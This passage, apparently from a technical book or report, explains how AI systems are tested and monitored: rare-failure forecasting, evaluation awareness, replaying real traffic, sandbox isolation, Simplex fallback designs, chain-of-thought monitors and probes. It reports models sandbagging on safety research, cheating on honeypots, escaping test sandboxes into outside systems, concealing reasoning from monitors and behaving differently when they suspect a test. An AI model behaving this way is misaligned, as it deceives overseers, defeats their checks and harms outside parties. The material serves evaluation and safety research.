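They also examined two ways to shorten the testing. Engineers can track how the failure rate falls as they repair faults and project the trend forward, but projecting it to one failure in a billion hours goes far beyond the data. Engineers can also combine several separately written programs, but Knight and Leveson had found that such programs fail together more often than chance would predict. To show that a particular set of programs almost never fails together, engineers would have to test the whole set for just as long.

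Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who has no initial opinion about the failure rate, which they represent by treating every rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, though the chance of another 10 is 99%. To be 99% sure of 1,000 more hours, the observer needs 99,000 clean ones.

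An observer who already has good reasons to expect high reliability, such as a proof or a long record with a very similar system, can be more confident after the same tests. But when the required reliability is extremely high, almost all of the confidence has to come from those reasons, which need their own evidence.

These results concern what testers can demonstrate, and a system may be extremely reliable even if nobody can show it. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, goes further and says that AI components currently cannot achieve his target for safety-critical tasks, about one failure in 100 million hours. Confirming by testing alone that a system had met this target would take about 34,000 years of failure-free running. For a new system, a more realistic aim is to show a modest level of reliability and limit the damage each failure can do, then widen the system's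 use as the evidence grows.

### Forecasting rare failures

A language model may answer millions of questions a day, so a developer may want to know about failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, estimated the risk of such failures from far fewer questions.

An ordinary test records only whether the model's answer was acceptable. But a question that gets a safe answer in the test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each question. They could often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to give a dangerous answer. When they couldn't, they asked the same question hundreds of times.

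They then looked at the riskiest questions. As the number of questions grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. Under their method, the negative natural logarithm of that probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions is multiplied by ten. Suppose it halves each time:

| Number of questions | −ln of the highest probability | Highest probability |
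|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A tester who has measured the first two rows can forecast the others. In this example, 1,000 questions would almost certainly produce no dangerous answer, but 100,000 would probably include one that draws a dangerous answer about once in seven attempts. In practice, the tester makes the forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest-scoring questions in the test.

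Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the smallest being 100 questions, the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the questions, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

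Small risks also add up across many questions. If each of a million questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99.99%.

These forecasts can cover rarer failures than the 3/n bound, but they offer no comparable guarantee. It takes about 3 million clean runs to support a limit of one failure in a million, whereas a forecast can use a thousand questions but assumes that the pattern among the riskiest ones continues. Jones and colleagues tested this only up to a few hundred thousand questions and on models from 2024. The tester also has to know which behaviour to measure, so the method would not have revealed KataGo's weakness to someone who had never thought of the ring.

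The questions in the test must also resemble those in later use. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source and did not let attackers adapt to the model's answers. A forecast based on 1,000 ordinary customer questions could be accurate for the next million customers and still fail to predict what happens when one attacker keeps rewording a request until it works.

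## Making the test match real use

The 3/n bound and the forecasts of rare failures both depend on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a company tests a model that answers customers' emails. The model mishandles 1% of simple emails and 10% of complicated ones, and a tenth of the test emails are complicated, so it fails on 1.9% of the test emails. If half of the emails customers actually send are complicated, its failure rate in real use will be 5.5%.

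A tester who knows the mix in real use can correct for this, as with the simulated flights in strong gusts. But the correction covers only the differences the tester knows about, and a model may detect others.

### Inputs, tools, length and incentives

The emails are an example of a difference in inputs, but a test can also differ from real use in its tools and safeguards. An agent that can only read a copy of a database during the test cannot delete records from the real one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of that model's tests and protections, says that OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the protections that surround the model in use. Those results therefore describe the model alone, and the finished product should do better.

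Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of its steps will fail about 1% of ten-step tasks but 9.5% of hundred-step ones.

Incentives include anything in the prompt or environment that suggests what the work is for and how someone will judge it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. A tester who had used only the capabilities framing would have overestimated how much the model helps safety researchers.

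The system tested must also be the one people will use. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that this version was better at AI research than the released model. METR's results are a reasonable upper limit on the released model's research ability but a weaker guide to its behavior.

### When a model notices the test

An image-recognition system tested only in daylight may fail at night without detecting the change. Testers can address this ordinary change of conditions by adding night-time photographs. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is harder to address because the model can react to any clue that reveals the test. For example, an implausible company name might change the result even if the name is irrelevant to the task.

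*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the clues that can reveal a test to a model into three kinds. The model may recognise a typical test format such as multiple choice, remember a well-known benchmark, or work out from the context that someone is checking a particular ability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Newer models may therefore detect a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

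Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* gives the scores on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. On transcripts of agents, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996.

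All the models guessed "test" too often. A model that always answers "test" recognises 100% of tests, so a recognition rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also knows how often the model mistakes real use for a test. Asking a model whether it is being tested can also make it suspect a test, so what it can tell when asked may differ from what it considers while working.

A tester can instead have a second model read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and score any remarks about testing. The scoring instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) cover hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", confident ones, and comments about being in a simulated environment. But this method misses any awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that its model's awareness is "not always verbalized".

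Researchers can use a linear probe to check whether a model's internal activity differs between test prompts and prompts from real use. The probe multiplies each number in part of that activity by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that test prompts get higher totals. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the best probe for each of six models scored above 0.7, meaning that it gave the test prompt the higher total in more than 70% of pairs containing one prompt of each kind.

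A probe can also learn the wrong distinction. If the test prompts are mathematics problems and the other prompts are casual chats, the probe may only be detecting mathematics. Outside testers usually can't use probes, which require access to the model's internals.

The published rates come from different measures. Particle.news' *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions* gives the 2025 figure below. Forkast reports a result from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures from an OpenAI study of six models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figures for internal activity from Anthropic's report.

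| Model and setting | Sign of awareness | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, automated tests | Responses that showed awareness | about 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's tests | Awareness at high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Six OpenAI models, one safety test | Remarks in the chain of thought | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models, comparable real use | Remarks in the chain of thought | 4.6% to 23.5% |
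| Claude Opus 5.5, automated tests | Internal activity linked to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, automated tests | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% |

Rows are comparable only if they use the same measure and similar tests. On Anthropic's measure, the rate has risen from 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI's models show the same trend. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

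To get the 43% figure, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Experiments that change the model's belief

A tester can measure the effect by giving a model the same task twice and changing only what the model is told about being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes such a comparison using a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting chance to cheat. When the honeypot included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

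The experiment took only a couple of days and used one honeypot, so peralice calls the results tentative, but they fit what Ghosh found when he told Claude Sonnet 5.5 that the session was recorded. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a benchmark task with accidental flaws, so its low cheating rate on other honeypots may be partly because it recognises them.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured how often six OpenAI models respected warnings during a task and compared the results with similar situations in records of real Codex use. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas testers usually fear that models will behave better in tests.

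The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, probably because it mistook the warning for the attacker's text.

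These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the failures, since a confusing case could cause both the guess and the failure. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

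Other experiments confirm that models can behave better or worse when they believe they are being tested. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model still refused dangerous requests from ordinary users, but complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

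Testers therefore can't correct a test's results just by knowing how often the model recognized that it was being tested. They have to measure how that awareness changes behavior for each model and each kind of test.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid many artificial clues by using real material. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* method, researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model and have a new model write the next reply. They first remove identifying information, and they use only conversations from people who allow it.

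OpenAI researchers tried the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see any data from real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that when the frequency of a misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is little better than chance. When asked, a model also recognised the standard tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time, though this is less impressive because models readily guess "test".

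Replaying has limits even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. The user in each conversation was responding to the old model, and the conversation might have gone differently with the new one. Replaying can also miss very rare failures, as any random sample can. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* still recommends traditional tests for such cases.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change what happens next. If the new model runs a command that the old one never ran, the records contain no response to it. OpenAI has another language model generate one, based on a copy of the project and the recorded tool calls. In simulations of this kind, covering more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a generated response can contradict an earlier one and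 reveal to the model being tested that it is in a simulation.

A test built from real traffic may not represent that traffic. For one set of benchmarks, OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates don't apply to average traffic.

### More realistic surroundings

Testers can also build new, more convincing scenarios. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. The measured rate of test awareness in its models has still risen. Ivanov says he made the tests in his LURE project indistinguishable from production data, but he is assessing his own tests, and a stronger model might still tell them apart.

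### Suppressing the internal signs

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness of being tested directly. They find a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model recognises a test, then reduce it while the model runs. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they altered its internal activity, it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

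Researchers had deliberately put the difference into that model, and the effects in ordinary models have been smaller. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

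The increase may not mean that the models behave worse in real use. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. If so, it would do this with real users too, and suppressing its awareness of testing would remove a protection. A tester could check this by suppressing the awareness while replaying real attempts at misuse. If the model became more cooperative there as well, this awareness was protecting real users. If nothing changed, the ordinary tests had probably made the model look safer than it is.

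### Does a remedy only hide awareness?

Each of these remedies may make a model's awareness of being tested harder to see without removing its effect. A more realistic test may draw fewer remarks about testing because the model is fooled, or because it leaves its suspicion out of its written reasoning. Discarding every run with such a remark still leaves the runs in which the model suspected a test but didn't write that down. Suppression has a similar limit. Anthropic found that it reduced stated awareness in Opus 4.6 but had much less effect on unstated awareness.

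OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. The 0% result is good evidence that Astra can stay within its limits in a test like this one, but it can't show whether Astra did so because it recognised the test.

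Testers can't reliably estimate how a model behaves in real use by looking only at runs without signs of test awareness. Those runs may involve different situations from the rest, and some may contain awareness that nobody detected. Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 5% of the others. The overall rate is about 3.3%, but 5% isn't necessarily a better estimate for real use.

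A better reply is to compare test results with later behaviour in real use. This comparison could have revealed errors in the GPT-5.4 predictions even if awareness had been measured incorrectly. It works only for behaviour that monitors can detect and that is common enough to observe. A test that gets the rate of a behaviour wrong can still be useful for ranking models. OpenAI found that models which scored better on its test of respecting warnings also tended to respect them more in real use.

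Developers can also aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its guidelines and allows it to say when it suspects one. The experiment with Fable measures progress towards this goal, because a consistent model would cheat at the same rate with and without the extra line. Consistent behaviour makes test results more reliable, though they may still show that the model can't be trusted. Fable 5.1 was far more consistent than Fable 5.2, but it cheated more than half of the time.

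None of these replies removes the uncertainty, and sometimes a test supports no conclusion. One outside evaluator declined to give Anthropic an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Realistic tests with real effects

Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had reached other organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. It then raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

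According to Business Standard, OpenAI's models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. So a tester can't assume that a model will stay within a boundary just because its task does. Evaluation awareness could make crossing the boundary more likely, because a model that thinks everything around it is simulated may treat a real server as part of the exercise.

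Isolation has to withstand the ability being tested, because a barrier that stops an ordinary program may not stop a model that is looking for security flaws. The tester should block all outside connections by default, provide copies of any services the model needs, and keep real passwords and customer data out of the environment. To study escapes safely, the tester can put a deliberately weak barrier inside a strong one. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox, or closed-off environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, although Mythos 5.2 is also more likely to suspect a test.

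The log should record every command and connection and be stored where the model can't change it. Someone must also watch the log during the run and be able to stop the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts people who can stop a workload. It also paused workloads that didn't meet its new requirements.

Logs also help correct results afterwards. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's run on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web. When it blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still answered eight correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

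Before letting a model into the environment, the tester should run a simple script that tries to break the rules.

| What the script does | Required result |
|---|---|
| Contacts an outside address set up for the purpose | The connection fails, and the log records the attempt |
| Tries to open the answer key or scoring code | The system refuses access |
| Tries to edit the log | The log stays unchanged |
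| Searches the environment for real passwords | It finds none |
| Submits a known correct solution | The solution passes |

The last check matters for safety as well as scoring, because a model may try to get around the rules when a task is impossible. The tester should repeat all of these checks after any change to the set-up, and confirm the model version and settings. Even routine tests are sometimes misconfigured. OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, for this reason.

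A script tries only the escape routes its writer thought of, so passing it doesn't prove that the isolation will hold against a capable model. Strict isolation can also reveal to the model that it is in a test, since most real offices have an internet connection. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the real setting more like the test. If an agent also works behind a barrier in daily use, with limited connections and the same monitoring, it can't use those restrictions to recognize a test.

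## Monitoring the system in operation

Even a realistic test covers only situations that someone imagined or recorded. A runtime monitor checks the cases that arise while a system is in use, and raises an alarm or blocks an action when needed. For example, a monitor that holds back any email from the model containing a promise of a refund over 500 euros will catch such a promise even if no tester thought of the customer's complaint.

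Testers can often reuse conditions from the specification to monitor the system. The program that checks whether every number in a summary also occurs in the report works as well after release as before. But a monitor may have to produce a result within a moment, and its mistakes affect real users, either by letting a harmful action through (a false pass) or by interrupting useful work (a false alarm).

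### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and robots have an established way to use a controller that they can't verify. Crenshaw (2008) credits it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. This Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. It works in five steps:

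1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
5. When the system is safe and stable again, the monitor can return control to the complex controller, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

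Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and a checker confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program fails this check or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The final list is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, and Sha notes that it could even be a person.

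A monitor for a moving vehicle often can't determine whether a command is correct. It only has to check that the simple controller could still recover afterwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the last point from which the car can stop.

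Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v² / (2 × 8) metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. If the monitor checks every half second, the car travels 10 metres between checks, so the brakes must take over when less than 35 metres remain, or earlier if the complex controller could accelerate between checks. The general rule, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin based on how fast the system can change and how long each time step lasts.

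The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's controller, a design that had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the 777 should stay within the conditions in which the simpler controller can keep it stable.

The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. The aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

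### What the architecture needs

Engineers need a boundary they can state and measure, enough time to act before the system crosses it, and a fallback that is safe from that point. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) points out that safe switching depends on how well engineers know the states from which the fallback can recover. The fallback takes over too often if they underestimate this set of states, and too late if they overestimate it.

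The monitor and the fallback must also keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes the monitor, nothing prevents an accident. An AI agent that can run commands might also stop or alter a monitor on the same computer, so engineers should run the monitor where the agent can't reach it.

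Many AI agents lack at least one of the three requirements.

| Agent | Known boundary | Enough time | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Yes: distance to people | Yes, if it moves slowly | Yes: stop |
| Coding agent working on a copy | Partly: forbidden files are easy to list, but hidden security holes are not | Yes: nothing takes effect until someone merges the change | Yes: discard the change |
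| Agent that trades shares | Yes: a maximum loss | Not always: prices can jump past the limit | Partly: selling quickly can increase the loss |
| Chatbot that gives personal advice | No: the same advice can help one person and harm another | Unclear: harm can build up over weeks | Partly: refer the person to someone else |

Engineers can supply some of what is missing. They can delay deletions by an hour so that a monitor has time to stop them, and they can keep every earlier version of a database so that restoring one becomes a fallback. Neither measure helps with the chatbot. Nobody can state its boundary precisely enough for a simple program to check, so its monitor has to be another fallible model.

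### Watching actions and their effects

An action monitor checks an agent's actions, including the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. Fixed rules can cover some actions, such as contacting a forbidden address. For the rest, developers train a classifier or prompt another language model to evaluate them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot and its replies for help with weapons, such as chemical weapons. Across 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary conversations that the system refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

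Agents are harder to monitor because the same command can be harmless or disastrous. Deleting a file may be routine tidying, or it may destroy the only backup. The monitor therefore needs to check effects as well as commands, for example by confirming that a backup still exists.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. OpenAI also says in *Path to Astra* that retrospective tests suggest the production safeguards it had at the time of the Hugging Face incident would have prevented it. Because those safeguards already existed, they weren't designed with hindsight, but a detection rate can't be estimated from one incident.

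Actions often don't reveal the reason for them. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, its wrong answers can look like honest mistakes.

### Reading the chain of thought

A second model can check an agent's chain of thought for the reason behind its actions. For example, the agent might write that it will make a failing test pass by special-casing the input, and then produce code in which the special case is hard to spot.

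In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested chain-of-thought monitoring on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought detected 95% of cases of two common kinds of cheating, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions detected 60%. The researchers then penalised the model in training for reasoning about cheating. It continued to cheat but often stopped mentioning it. Developers who rely on chain-of-thought monitoring therefore have a strong reason not to train the model on what the monitor finds.

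Anthropic researchers obtained much lower figures in 2025 with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model usually has to do some planning to cheat on a programming task, and it writes that planning down, but it can copy an answer from a hint without planning.

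### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) takes this definition from Guan and colleagues, whose tests OpenAI researchers developed and released. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of test, in which the monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer:

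- In an intervention test, researchers ask a question with and without an outside influence, such as a hint. If the influence changes the model's behaviour, the monitor has to find it in the reasoning.
- In a process test, the monitor looks for the steps needed to solve the task.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the final answer, such as whether it is harmful.

For outcome-property tests, the score is the geometric mean of the share of positive cases the monitor flags and the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of positive cases and clears 60% of negative cases scores √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no negative cases.

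*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses another score for interventions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of runs without a hint and 80% with one. At least half of its successes with the hint must be due to the hint. If the monitor attributes 30% of these successes to the hint, its score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. This score doesn't penalize the monitor for successes that the hint didn't cause. But a monitor that attributes every success to the hint gets the maximum score of 1, so a tester should also report how often the monitor attributes successes to a hint when there is none.

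Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with a version that generates text by refining it in several passes. This version wrote shorter chains of thought on every test but was about as easy to monitor. So a model with a different design or shorter chains of thought isn't always harder to monitor.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

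On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chain of thought was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack, a technology publication, quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was also "significantly lower" for most output lengths when the monitor could read everything. Shorter reasoning therefore can't fully explain the difference.

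OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their own chain of thought, such as changing its style or leaving something out. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes success rates of 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). A model with more control could hide more, but the figures don't measure how much it does hide. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the link between this control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test.

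When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, mostly on tasks that need little written reasoning. The company found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it expects the risk to be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a harmful plan without mentioning it, much as a conspirator's notebook might contain only train times. This seems right, so a monitor needs to check the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

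AI systems may also be able to do a growing range of tasks with little written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes without using a chain of thought itself. The Institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and it did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent.

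OpenAI attributes the decline to greater intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for intelligence alone to explain and points to recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more internal computation before it writes each word. OpenAI says Astra uses little recurrent depth and that the effect is small. Outsiders can't settle the question without comparing versions of the model trained with and without the technique.

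The decline also makes other results harder to interpret, such as the simulated coding tasks in which Astra received half as many misbehaviour flags as Sol. Suppose each model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tasks, and the monitor detects 90% of Sol's cases but only 45% of Astra's. Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's monitor reads actions as well as reasoning, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitors that see only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models, so such a large drop in detection is unlikely, but the flag counts alone can't rule it out. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider that absence alongside the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

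### Reading internal activity

A monitor can also use the model's internal activity, so it doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that make up this activity. Researchers also use linear probes to detect evaluation awareness. A probe takes little extra compute because the model has already calculated the numbers.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chats would trigger an alarm, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. But ordinary chats are easy to tell apart from deception, and false alarms might be much more common in other chats, such as those where a novelist asks for a liar's dialogue. The researchers judged the probes not yet good enough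 to be a robust defence.

A probe is also specific to one model. If that model is trained further, the probe may no longer detect the same thing, so testers have to measure its detection rate again. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI describing monitors based on internal activity as an alternative it is still investigating.

### How to test an explanation

A probe can show that a pattern of activity accompanies a behaviour, but not that it causes it. Researchers can sometimes identify the cause even when they understand only part of a model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They concluded that its internal activity first represents Texas and then leads to Austin. To test this, they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

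Testers can treat any explanation as a prediction:

1. Write down what the explanation implies for new inputs, and then run them.
2. Change the activity that supposedly causes the behaviour, and see if the behaviour changes as predicted.
3. Make an equally large change to unrelated activity. If this has the same effect, the explanation has little support.

A model's account of its own reasoning also needs to be checked against other evidence. When researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the standard school method. Haiku's internal activity instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

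An explanation that survives these tests can show engineers what to monitor. If they know which internal activity leads an agent to write special cases for tests, they can watch for it even when the code and the written reasoning look normal. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so finding no known warning signs is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

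### Why most alarms are false

When harmful actions are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its roughly 10,100 alarms are real. If a person takes two minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 336 hours.

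Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for another. These settings are illustrative:

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on slight suspicion | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Middle setting | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flag only strong suspicion | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

How readily a monitor should intervene depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed danger. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with the F-16's ground-collision system. Lift doors that stop unnecessarily do little harm, because people can take the stairs, so engineers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid hitting anyone. But one pilot said that if the F-16's system pulled the aircraft up unnecessarily even once, pilots would probably switch it off and lose its protection.

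Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers decided from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground.

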